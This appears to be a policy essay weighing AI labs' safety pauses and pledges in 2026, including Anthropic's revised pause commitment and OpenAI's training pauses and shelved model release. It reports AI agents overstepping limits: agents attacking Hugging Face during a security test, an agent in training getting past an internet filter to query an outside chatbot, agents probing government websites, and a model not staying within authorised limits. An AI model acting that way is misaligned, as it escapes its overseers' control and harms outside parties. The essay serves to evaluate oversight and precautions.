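Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in a new version of its safety policy, in force from 24 February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

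The exception makes some sense, because a pause prevents less harm if a rival soon builds an equally dangerous model. But Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the promise, so it could have included the exception from the start. A company that can rewrite its promise before the sign appears is only weakly bound by it. A later judge can still apply the old wording to each new model and see when Anthropic would have had to stop.

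OpenAI's pauses in training came after incidents. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

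*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

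OpenAI's safety framework already defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability. When the company decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, it restricted access to the model's full abilities to a small group of testers, which resembles an if-then commitment. The condition for ending the September pause is much vaguer, since OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders could check a condition such as a stated number of test runs without an escape, but they cannot check the company's confidence.

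| Precaution | What would show it was unneeded | What would show it was unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge, until February | No later model would have met the old condition for a pause | A pause would have cost more than the harm it could be expected to prevent while rivals carried on |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | The same agents make no further escapes in a sealed copy of the old system | OpenAI knew of a cheaper control that would have worked as well |
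| The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Wider tests show that the model would have caused no serious harm with its original safeguards | The failures OpenAI had seen were too rare or trivial to outweigh the value of releasing it |

The September escape, in which an agent evaded its restrictions, came about three weeks after OpenAI let its largest run go ahead. The danger had not passed, so the August pause was probably not a response to a false alarm, though it may not have achieved much. Whether two weeks was a reasonable length depends on what OpenAI expected to fix in that time, which a forecast dated early August would show.

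Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Those evaluators could keep the dated forecasts and run the sealed tests, if the companies let them publish their results whether they make a pause look wise or unnecessary.
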